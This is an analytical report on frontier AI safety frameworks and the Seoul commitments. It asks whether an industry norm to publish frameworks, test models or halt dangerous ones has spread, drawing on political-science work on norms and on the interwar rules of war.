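# What the Spreading Norm of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Prescribes

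## What is a frontier AI safety framework, and what norm is said to be spreading?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks cover a few dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models that operate or carry out AI research without people directing them. Developers give these documents different titles. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and the coding company Magic has an AGI Readiness Policy. In this report, "framework" refers to all of them.

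A framework applies to models in general, including future ones, while a system card reports a company's test results for one particular model. A framework also differs from a law because the company writes it, applies it to its own models and can revise it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes frameworks as the most detailed kind of voluntary risk management that AI companies now practise. It also describes their effect as uncertain, partly because outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies comply.

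Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which researches dangerous capabilities in AI models. People who follow the industry often describe this growth as the spread of a norm, meaning a shared expectation about what such companies ought to do. This description does not specify what the norm requires. The expectation might be that a company publishes a document, that it tests its models, or that it holds back any model it cannot make safe.

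### How an if-then commitment works

If-then commitments make up much of a framework's substance. The developer promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, and to delay release or development if it needs time to prepare them. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer whose author helped develop the idea, works through an example not tied to any particular company.

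The danger in the example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The capability threshold, or "tripwire" in the primer, is the point at which the model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon with catastrophic effects. Below that point, the commitment requires only the tests.

The developer then has to find out how close a model is. Ideally, researchers would give people without deep expertise basic equipment, access to the model and an instruction to make a weapon, then compare their success with that of a control group without the model. Nobody can run such an experiment, but researchers can approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute for the pathogen, or have a human expert play the future model over a chat channel, to learn which steps give novices the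 most trouble. Both methods are slow and expensive. When the primer appeared, developers mostly ran much simpler tests, such as sets of questions on biology and chemistry.

A model that does badly on a simple test of this sort is unlikely to replace an expert, so the developer can carry on. A good score removes that reassurance, but the model may still be of little use to someone at a laboratory bench. The results can also mislead. A model can look weak because the testers did not prompt it skilfully or give it the right tools, or strong because it memorised similar questions in training. Some developers therefore leave a buffer and bring in the safeguards when a model seems near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed.

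The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models without a positive finding of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon.

The safeguards in the primer's example have to deal with two weaknesses of current models. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around the refusals with the right prompts, which is called jailbreaking. Anyone who obtains the model's weights (its numerical parameters) can also remove the refusal training entirely. The developer therefore promises to release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting dangerous help, and to store it where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.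 To check the first promise, it can have a "red team" attack the safeguards and count them as sufficient only if the attack fails.

Finally, if the developer cannot put those safeguards in place, it should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. According to the primer, this means in practice that the developer would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs, before a model with the dangerous capability existed.

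Such a commitment is attractive partly because people who disagree about AI can accept it. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can expect serious safeguards soon, while someone who thinks the danger is remote can expect to pay for little more than some tests. But a company that signs may not believe in the future in which the expensive obligations would apply, so its signature is weak evidence that it would meet them.

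### Developing a model, using it and releasing it

The word "stop" can apply to developing a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it. A company develops a model by training it with large amounts of data and computing power. Its staff may then use the model before the public has access, for instance to write software or help with research. The company releases the model either through a service it controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. It can later restrict or withdraw a service, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied.

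Some dangers begin before release. Thieves can steal a model's weights once they exist, and a model that acts on its own may do damage inside the company's systems. The early proposal in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) therefore set a different response for each failure. If a developer could not prevent its model from helping with biological weapons, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even to its own staff. If it could not protect the weights from theft, it would have to secure them as well as possible and avoid developing more models with such capabilities until its security was good enough.

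Several companies set similar conditions. OpenAI requires a model at the level it calls High to have adequate safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. At the level it calls Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the technology group G42, which restricts deployment when it cannot reach the necessary level of deployment safeguards and pauses further development of capabilities when it cannot reach the necessary level of security. Amazon's condition is narrower. According to Bengio and colleagues, if a model crosses one of Amazon's thresholds, the company will not release it to the public without appropriate safeguards. This does not cover training or internal use, so a company could meet the condition and still go on building the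 next model.

### From one policy to twelve

METR, then called ARC Evals, worked out the idea in 2023 and discussed it with several parties. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September that year, and METR published its own account a week later. METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, and that governments could eventually base rules on the experience. It did not expect voluntary promises alone to be enough.

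The first of those hopes was nearly fulfilled. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced Anthropic's 2026 revision of its framework, credits the company's example with encouraging them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account, though the order of events fits it. In May 2024, at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul, sixteen developers agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. When METR first compared policies, in August 2024, only three were available.

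The number of frameworks then rose quickly. More than half of the twelve that Bengio and colleagues counted in November 2025 dated from that year. Meanwhile, lawmakers had begun to take up the idea in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, also gives a total of twelve for 2026, including Anthropic's. By then Anthropic had dropped its original promise to pause, and GovAI feared that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

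### The life cycle of a norm

Political scientists' standard model for a sequence like this one comes from Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divide its life into three stages. In the first, emergence, people with strong convictions about how others ought to behave ("norm entrepreneurs") persuade a few leading actors to adopt the norm. If enough actors join, the norm may reach a tipping point and begin to cascade. Adoption then speeds up because others have adopted, and latecomers join to look legitimate, to conform, or to think well of themselves. Women's suffrage, for example, took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, and some forty-eight states followed in the next twenty years. In the last stage, internalization,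 actors follow the norm without debating it, though many norms never get that far.

The model may fit AI companies. METR looks like a norm entrepreneur, Anthropic looks like an early leader, and the rise from three frameworks to twelve in about sixteen months resembles a cascade. But the model describes states rather than companies, and the numbers here are tiny. A deadline could also explain the timing. The companies that signed in Seoul had undertaken to have their frameworks ready for the next summit, in France in early 2025, which would produce a burst of documents even if no company was influenced by the others.

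A more serious difficulty is that the companies did not all adopt the same thing. Finnemore and Sikkink warn against treating sovereignty or slavery as a single norm, since each was a collection of norms whose mix changed over time. A framework is also a collection, which METR breaks down into nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, rules on when to test, and conditions for halting. Only three of the nine appear in all twelve frameworks: safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the framework itself. Nine companies set capability thresholds. Nine state conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but going by METR's lists, only six state both. Those six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) are also the only ones whose frameworks contain every element.

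The twelve frameworks in this count are quite different from one another. Cohere, a Canadian developer, concentrates on harms such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. The chip maker Nvidia gives models a risk score, and a higher score requires more documentation and approval from more senior staff. Even the three early frameworks differed in an important respect. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, OpenAI and Anthropic specified in 2024 how they would respond to each level of capability, whereas Google DeepMind left responses to be decided case by case and said it planned to specify them later.

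Companies also change a framework's contents while keeping its title. METR's December 2025 comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its running index, *Published company policies*, has since listed version 3.1. A company still counts as an adopter after any revision, however much the revision removes.

### Publish, test or stop

The norm may require one of three things of a developer. The first is to publish a framework. This takes little beyond staff time and some exposure to criticism, and anyone can check online whether a company has done it. The second is to test its models for dangerous capabilities at stated times. This is more demanding, since good tests need specialists and can delay a launch, and outsiders depend largely on what the company chooses to report. The third is to stop developing or releasing a model when safeguards are inadequate. A company that complied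 might lose revenue and fall behind its competitors. Observers could wait years for a case that tested this duty, and might not recognise one when it came.

A company can publish a framework that calls for hardly any testing, or test carefully and release the model whatever the result. But it needs to have run tests to stop for good reason.

The original idea arguably centered on a demanding duty to stop. METR's list of what a good policy should contain included whether the developer was prepared to pause further capability improvements until its protections caught up. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement of its policy for the British government, called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the policy's most notable feature. However, METR suggested that a developer might continue if it believed that other developers' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted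 every other means of preventing them, provided it openly told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

The claim to be tested is that a vague norm spread through the industry while this demanding core did not. Specificity is how clearly a norm states who must do what, when, and with which exceptions, while demandingness is how much a company must do or give up to comply. "Publish a framework" is fairly specific and undemanding, so if that was the norm that spread, its low demands may explain its success better than vagueness does. The core also spread at least partly, since eight of the twelve companies put conditions for halting development in writing. The claim therefore depends on whether those passages are clear enough to bind anyone, and whether companies act on them.

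Finnemore and Sikkink report that some scholars argue clear and specific norms are more likely to be effective, which seems to conflict with the claim that a vague norm can do well. The two ideas are compatible if winning adopters is separate from changing their conduct, and a norm may win adopters quickly because it requires so little change.

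## How can one tell what a norm prescribes and how specific it is?

Whether AI developers share an expectation to publish, test or stop depends partly on what counts as evidence of a norm. Political scientists have argued about this for decades, mostly in studies of war, human rights and the environment. They have developed ways to distinguish a norm from a habit or an ideal, to separate its parts, and to judge how clear and firm it is.

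### What makes an expectation a norm

Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, argues that a norm needs an actor, an action and a sense that the actor ought to perform the action. A community must also share this expectation, and it must be specific enough to identify violators. "American adults drink coffee in the morning" has an actor and an action, but nobody reproaches adults who skip it, so the sentence describes a habit. "Elections ought to be regulated" lacks an actor, and Jurkovich classes it as a moral principle. "Good governments ought to regulate elections to ensure they are free and fair" is a norm, because observers can identify a government that fails to do so.

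This distinction matters because norms are supposed to work through social pressure, and critics cannot shame a violator they cannot identify. Jurkovich discusses Hadden and Seybert, who asked why the "sustainable development norm" had not changed states' behaviour as the life-cycle model would predict. Jurkovich answers that no such norm exists. States agree that sustainable development is good and have signed agreements to promote it, but they do not share an expectation about who must do what. Hadden and Seybert took this ambiguity as a sign that states were still defining the norm. Jurkovich objects that many attempts to create norms, perhaps most, never succeed, so counting unfinished attempts as norms risks comparing unlike things. By the same reasoning, the belief that companies should handle dangerous AI responsibly is not yet a norm, because it does not specify what they must do.

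An expectation can be clear and still be optional. The philosopher J. O. Urmson imagined a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. Everyone would admire him, but nobody could have told him beforehand that it was his duty. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, which means they are good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Jurkovich puts most charitable giving, and perhaps some conduct of states, in this class. In April 2017, forty-one donors pledged six billion dollars in humanitarian aid for Syria. The pledge earned them praise, but she doubts that a donor who failed to pay would face serious consequences from other states.

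Praise is poor evidence of a norm, and so is an actor's own statement that it did the right thing, because both also accompany acts that go beyond what is required. Jurkovich looks instead at what happens when someone does not comply. She treats disapproval or some other social penalty as both necessary and sufficient evidence of a norm. If observers applauded one company for holding back a model and thought no worse of its rivals for releasing theirs, holding back would be admirable, but no norm would require it.

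The test is hard to use when nobody has broken the norm or a breach stays secret, because there is no reaction to observe. Silence may mean that everyone complies, that nobody cares about breaches, or that nobody can see them. It also matters who disapproves. Jurkovich asks scholars to state among whom they think a norm exists, since governments may share an expectation that their citizens do not. Campaigners' anger at a company is evidence of what campaigners expect, but other companies may expect something else.

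A law does not prove that a norm exists either, because a law can bind people who have never heard of it, whereas a norm exists only if people share it. Jurkovich recalls that students in her college dormitory streamed films illegally without anyone thinking less of them. The United States has ratified the Convention against Torture, yet in a 2016 Reuters poll 63 percent of American respondents called torture "often" or "sometimes" justified, and only 15 percent said it never was.

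### How actors can adopt different parts

Carla Winston's *Norm structure, diffusion, and evolution* (2018) divides a norm into a problem, a value and a behaviour, where the value calls for the behaviour as a response to the problem. Suppose three new governments each have to deal with atrocities from a civil war. One cares most about justice for the victims and puts the perpetrators on trial. Another cares most about reconciliation and sets up a truth commission. The third also sets up a truth commission, but does so because it fears that trials would provoke the army. An observer could say that all three have adopted the norm of dealing with past crimes, although their actions or reasons differ. Winston calls a family of related problems, values and behaviours a norm cluster. Her account explains how something with one name can spread among actors who do not behave alike.

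*Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters* (Lantis and Wunderlich, 2018) uses the same term, "norm cluster", for something larger, a collection of distinct norms at the centre of a regime (the rules and institutions governing one area). The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, combines a duty not to acquire nuclear weapons, a duty to pursue disarmament, and a right to civilian nuclear technology. The paper compares the disarmament norm with the norm against assassinating foreign adversaries, which has no such regime. It distinguishes the robustness of a single norm from the "resiliency" of a cluster, and finds that resilient structures can help a cluster last even while states challenge one of its norms.

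A cluster of norms may survive even if its most demanding norm is poorly followed. For example, states with nuclear weapons have stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades while other members complain that they do too little to disarm.

Frontier AI frameworks look like clusters in both senses. A duty to protect model weights and a duty to run tests are separate norms, as in Lantis and Wunderlich's usage, and METR found that companies had adopted different selections of its nine elements. Companies may also attach different behaviours to the same problem within one element, such as conditions for halting, which is closer to Winston's usage. Counting frameworks does not capture either kind of variation.

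Actors may also agree on what to do without agreeing why. Anette Stimmer observes in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (2025) that actors promote the reading of a norm that suits their interests and values, within the limits of what others expect. Her typology sorts the outcomes by whether the parties come to agree on the justification, the action, both or neither. Agreement on both clarifies the norm. If they agree only on the justification, they appeal to the same principle but still behave differently. If they agree only on the action, they behave alike for the time being, and an observer who looks only at their conduct will see a consensus.

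Parties that agree only on an action, and not on the reason for it, may disagree in the next case. Two governments might both withdraw troops from a disputed territory, one because it thinks the occupation is unlawful and the other because the occupation has become expensive. If the next territory were cheap to hold, they would probably disagree about whether to withdraw. A government's stated reason is therefore part of the evidence about what it will do in new cases.

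### Legro's test of norms in war

If clear and widely accepted norms restrain behaviour better than vague and disputed ones, the difference should show when obeying them becomes a disadvantage. In *Which Norms Matter?*, Jeffrey Legro (1997) tested this with three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to limit between the world wars. He argued that earlier research had misjudged the effects of norms because of its concepts and methods. Scholars tended to study norms that had worked, and sometimes inferred a norm's strength from the obedience they wanted to explain. Legro therefore measured each norm's robustness using evidence from before the Second World War, so that his predictions could turn out to be wrong.

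He used three measures. Specificity is how well states have defined and understood what a rule forbids. Durability is how long the rule has been in effect and how it has stood up to challenges, including whether violators were penalized. Concordance is how widely states accept the rule in their diplomacy and treaties, and whether they attach conditions to their acceptance.

The rule on submarines met these standards well. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which governments reaffirmed in a protocol of 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first bringing the people on board to safety, except in narrow circumstances. After Germany waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, governments restated the restrictions. All the main naval powers, including Germany, accepted the protocol.

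The rule against chemical weapons was less secure. The Geneva Protocol's 1925 ban on using poisonous gas in war was fairly simple, but governments disagreed about whether it covered tear gas. Many reserved the right to use gas if it was used against them. Neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the protocol by 1939, and Italy used gas in Ethiopia despite having ratified it.

Strategic bombing, which targets an enemy's cities and industry far from the front, had the weakest rule. Lawyers drafted a code at The Hague in 1923, but governments never adopted it. They could not agree on what counted as a military target in a city where people lived beside the factories.

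Chemical warfare saw the most restraint in the Second World War, although robustness alone would have predicted the most in submarine warfare, less in chemical warfare, and the least in bombing. A German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning on 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war. The commander was under orders to observe the rules and had apparently mistaken her for an armed ship, but Germany then lifted its restrictions in stages and by August 1940 had declared unrestricted warfare around Britain. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities for some months, then bombed them on an enormous scale. The armies fighting in Europe held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, although Japan used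 gas in China.

Legro explains the pattern by the armed forces' organizational culture, meaning their settled beliefs about how they should fight. German submarine officers had concluded from the First World War that submarines were for attacking merchant shipping. They had planned and trained accordingly, and they pressed for fewer restrictions. The Royal Navy thought in terms of battleships and saw the submarine as an auxiliary against enemy warships, so its commanders had less interest in sinking merchant ships on sight. The Royal Air Force had built its identity on strategic bombing, while the German air force put more weight on supporting the army. Gas had little support in most armies, since officers saw it as a nuisance that did not fit their way of fighting.

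Culture in this sense affects behaviour well before anyone decides whether to obey a rule, because it shapes which weapons an organization buys, which plans are ready when a crisis comes, and what advice political leaders hear. A government that wants to keep a rule may find that its forces have prepared only to break it, or have never prepared to break it.

Legro concludes that norms matter more than sceptics claim but less than their supporters suppose. Other scholars give norms more credit. In a chapter of *The Culture of National Security* (1996), Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald show that fear of retaliation, the obvious rival explanation, cannot fully account for the non-use of gas. The United States did not use gas against Japan, although it had no retaliation in kind to fear, and they point to similar restraint in Korea, Vietnam and the French war in Algeria. They think the prohibition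 itself was part of the reason. Legro's account would also explain the American case, by the army's dislike of gas, but that dislike may have come partly from the prohibition. If so, it is hard to treat military culture and the norm as competing causes.

In *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms*, Wrage sees more moral restraint in the early months of the war than one would expect from a weak rule. The British refrained from bombing German warships in dry dock for fear of killing civilians. He attributes this restraint to the moral principle, to political and strategic interests that also favored it, and to bombers that were not yet accurate enough to achieve much. This reading is compatible with Legro's main finding, but it suggests that a norm may hold because compliance requires little sacrifice at the time, and that its real strength becomes clear only when compliance requires more.

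Three kinds of warfare in a single war cannot prove a general law, and another scholar might rank the three rules differently. Still, the submarine case counts against the hope that careful drafting will secure compliance, because states accepted a specific rule in writing and abandoned it once it conflicted with a method they thought might win the war.

### Specificity, demandingness and obligation

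Legro's measures do not include how demanding a rule is, and the rule for submarines was very hard to follow. A submarine was slow under water, thinly built, and safe mainly because it was hidden. To follow the rule it had to surface, where even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink it, and it had almost no room for the people it was supposed to protect. The rule was therefore highly specific and, at least for a navy that wanted to attack trade, highly demanding. It was much less demanding for Britain, which controlled the surface of the sea and did not depend on submarines to blockade Germany. A rule with the same wording can thus be more demanding for one actor than for another.

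Rules also differ in how binding they are. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane and colleagues propose three measures of how far states have turned an arrangement into law. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those who accept it, so that others may judge their conduct by legal standards. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states have given to third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rule or to settle disputes over it. The three can vary independently. American and Soviet arms control treaties were binding and very precise, but neither side let an outside court rule on them. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer was also binding, but it was vague about what its members had to do until a later protocol added numerical limits.

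Precision in this scheme is close to what Legro calls specificity. Obligation is separate from both specificity and demandingness. In Urmson's example, a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. The act is specific and extremely demanding, but he has no obligation to perform it. A rule that drivers must carry their licence is specific and obligatory but undemanding. "Put your children first" may be both obligatory and demanding, but it is not specific, because parents can disagree about what it requires.

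Calling a promise "strong" can obscure whether it is binding, specific and demanding. A company may use emphatic language, which suggests obligation, about an act it has hardly defined. It may also describe an expensive measure in great detail but introduce it with "we may consider", which does not commit the company to carrying it out. A promise needs all three properties to change the company's behaviour, and each can be missing for a different reason. Vagueness may come from honest uncertainty about a new technology, while a weak verb is usually a deliberate choice.

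Delegation doesn't correspond directly to any of the three properties, but in practice it affects all of them. If no outside party has the authority to interpret a rule, the actor that bears the burden of complying also decides what counts as compliance.

### When disputes weaken a norm

Actors who have accepted a norm still argue about it, and some of these arguments do not weaken it. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (working paper 2013, journal article 2020). In a dispute over application, the parties accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a case or what it requires there, as when two officials disagree about whether a method of interrogation amounts to torture. In a dispute over validity, at least one party denies that the norm deserves to be followed, as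 when an official says that the state should be free to torture suspected terrorists.

Arguments over application can even strengthen a norm, since the parties work out its meaning as they argue and repeat that it binds them. Arguments over validity are more dangerous. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann with Max Lesch, Antonio Arcudi and Anton Peez, studies cases including the prohibition of torture, the moratorium on commercial whaling and the responsibility to protect populations from mass atrocities. It finds that norms lose robustness when challenges to their validity become widespread. A lone objector, even a powerful one, may do less damage than expected, particularly if others contradict it.

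In practice the two kinds of dispute can be hard to tell apart. An actor that wants to escape a norm has good reason to present its case as a question of interpretation, because open rejection would attract more criticism. If it keeps finding that the norm does not apply to it, the norm has lost its force for that actor, whatever the actor says. The two are therefore best distinguished by comparing several episodes and checking whether the actor's interpretations always favour it.

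Deitelhoff and Zimmermann judge a norm's robustness by words (whether actors accept the norm and how they react to violations) and by conduct (whether they comply and put it into practice). Beth Simmons and Hyeran Jo add in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* (2019) that support should be broad, and that one should look for it in the beliefs, statements and actions of many kinds of actor. They apply this to international criminal law, where loud objections from some governments can hide support from other governments, courts and even armed groups. Stimmer relates a norm's strength to how clear the shared expectations are, how many important actors hold them, and how many situations they cover.

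The number of companies that support a norm can also mislead. There are only a dozen or so, so one company's departure may leave a large part of the industry's capacity to build the most capable models outside the norm. Twelve companies may also sign the same commitment and each interpret it differently. A measure of support for frontier AI frameworks therefore has to state which duty the companies support.

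### Six questions to ask of a clause

The scholarship has no ready-made checklist for company documents, so this report draws on it to devise six questions for any clause: who is bound, to what act, on what trigger, who decides, with what exceptions, and how an outsider could check. The actor and the act come from Jurkovich's definition, and the question about checking comes from her requirement that violators be identifiable. The trigger and the exceptions spell out what Legro calls specificity and Abbott and colleagues call precision. The question of who decides is a simple version of delegation.

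The submarine protocol of 1936 is a useful trial because it is short and its history is well known.

| Question | The submarine rule |
|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The warships of every state that accepted the protocol, including submarines |
| To what act? | To bring passengers, crew and ship's papers to a place of safety |
| On what trigger? | Before sinking or disabling a merchant vessel |
| Who decides? | In practice the commander at sea and his superiors; the protocol names no outside judge |
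| With what exceptions? | The vessel persistently refuses to stop when properly summoned, or actively resists visit or search |
| How could an outsider check? | From survivors, other ships and, after the war, logs and orders; the protocol provides for no inspection |

Few promises are this exact about the required act, and the drafters had clearly thought about evasion. A commander could not simply order everyone into the lifeboats, because boats counted as a place of safety only if the weather and the nearness of land or another ship made them safe.

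The difficulties are in the lower half of the table. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and to ram them if they could. The protocol did not specify whether such a ship was still a merchant vessel, or whether a radio report amounted to active resistance. These were disputes over application in Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's sense, but because there was no judge, each navy could settle them in its own favour.

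The Nuremberg tribunal clarified the rule in 1946, six years too late for the ships in question, when it tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines. The judges declined to find him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships. They did find that he had broken the protocol by ordering the sinking of neutral ships without warning in zones that Germany had declared closed. But they did not base his sentence on those breaches, because Britain and the United States had also sunk ships on sight.

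These questions show where the submarine rule was weak more exactly than a general rating of "high specificity" would. The rule was clear about the act and the trigger, less clear about how the exceptions applied in an actual war, and contained almost nothing about judgment and verification. A company clause may have different weaknesses, such as a trigger that only the company can measure, or a required act, like "appropriate mitigations", that could mean almost anything.

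The six answers describe a text but do not add up to a score, because a clause with one fatal gap may be worth less than a clause with several small ones, and two careful readers may disagree about whether an exception is narrow. Demandingness and obligation also need separate judgments. For a company, demandingness depends on how much money, time and competitive position it would lose by complying, while obligation depends on the verb it chose and on whether anyone can hold it to the commitment. As written, the submarine rule would pass most of the test, but it failed because of two things the table leaves out, the burden of obeying it and the plans that navies had already made.

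## Does the norm require companies to publish a framework?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest AI developers have come to signing a common rule. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, and sixteen organisations accepted them that day. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It consists of an opening passage and eight numbered paragraphs.

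The duty to publish is in the opening passage. The organisations commit to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, in line with the numbered paragraphs, and to show how they have done so in a framework on severe risks, published by the next summit, in France. The framework was therefore supposed to prove what a company had done, which is a lot to expect because frameworks mostly describe what a company plans to do.

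### What the companies promised in Seoul

Under the first numbered paragraph, a company must assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also draw on test results "as appropriate", including those of outside evaluators and governments. Strictly speaking, the company can therefore decide which tests its assessment needs. The opening passage is firmer about testing, since the signatories affirm that they will have people inside and outside the company attack their models to look for severe and novel threats.

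The second paragraph requires each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to monitor how close its models are to them. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. Governments and other trusted parties should contribute, but the company decides. It can define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Whichever measure it picks, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

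The third paragraph requires a company to explain how it will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights. The fourth requires it to describe the process it intends to follow if a model reaches a threshold. The company may continue to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

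That last promise covers development and deployment, and it has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. But the company itself sets the threshold, measures the risk and judges the safeguards. A company that set its threshold very high could sign without ever expecting to have to stop.

The other four paragraphs are mostly about organisation and openness. Companies commit to keep investing in their ability to manage these risks and to assign people and resources to the work. They will report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They will also explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing their models and their compliance, so a company could satisfy this paragraph by writing that outsiders take no part.

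Publishing a framework was the only thing the companies had to do by a particular date. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), gave a prominent place to the promise not to develop or deploy. It quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who particularly welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until they can make them safe. Someone who read only the announcement might have thought the agreement was chiefly about halting dangerous models.

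### The publication duty under the six questions

| Question | The duty to publish |
|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The organisations that signed, as developers of "frontier AI" |
| To what act? | To publish a safety framework focused on severe risks that demonstrates how they have met the other commitments |
| On what trigger? | A date: the AI summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025 |
| Who decides? | In practice each company; the text names nobody to accept or reject a document |
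| With what exceptions? | None for publication itself; companies may withhold some details of how they carry out the commitments |
| How could an outsider check? | By looking at the company's website, though judging the contents is harder |

A calendar date is a much better trigger than a capability level, because nobody can argue about whether it has arrived. The definition of frontier AI is more open to argument. The commitments apply only to frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company that had fallen behind could say that it no longer had any such models and so had nothing to write a framework about. No outside judge exists to reject this excuse, though it would be a weak one, since the companies signed by name and accepted the deadline regardless of how good their models would be when it came.

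The signatories also agreed that if they change their approach after publication as the science develops, they must tell the public what they changed and why. Companies do not seem to have kept this promise consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders have difficulty telling a sensible adjustment from a retreat from its commitments.

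### Who signed and who has published

Nine of the original sixteen were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. On 7 February 2025, days before the deadline, the British government added four more. According to MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, they were Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

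Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. By mid-March 2025, about a month after the summit, METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed eleven frameworks, ten from original signatories and one from Magic. So there were probably at most eleven on the day of the deadline, or ten without xAI's draft. Nvidia was late, but METR (2025) included its framework in a comparison also dated March 2025, which brought the total to twelve of the twenty signatories.

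In December 2025 the METR index still included the same twelve companies. It listed six signatories as having published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two signatories missing from the index, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that METR did not count as frameworks for severe risks.

More recent evidence covers only some of these companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). It also found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had never signed. For the remaining signatories, METR's list of December 2025 is the latest complete count.

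This timing suggests that the deadline mattered more than any cascade. In a cascade, the holdouts should have felt more pressure once a majority had published, yet no other company published for at least nine months. The numbers are too small to rule out imitation, though, and the best-known American developers had all published by then, so few prominent companies were left.

Publication also varies by country. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework by December 2025. Of the nine signatories from elsewhere, Cohere, Naver and G42 had published one, and the other six, including all three Chinese signatories, had not.

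Chinese developers had made similar promises at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared China's AI Safety Commitments with Seoul's and found much the same language on red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and organising a company to keep its systems secure. It thought this similarity could lead to further agreement at the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments shortly before Paris, but neither had published a framework by the end of the year. Developers may therefore agree more widely on how they should behave than on whether each of them should publish a framework.

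The American exceptions are IBM and Inflection. When the British government announced the commitments, it quoted Inflection co-founder Reid Hoffman as saying the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework with others in France. Nineteen months later, METR's list still did not include a framework from Inflection.

### What a document must contain to count

The number of frameworks depends on what counts as one. METR leaves out IBM because the company summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks. It also leaves out Samsung, whose safety framework is for AI that runs on the user's own device. Including both would bring the count to fourteen out of twenty.

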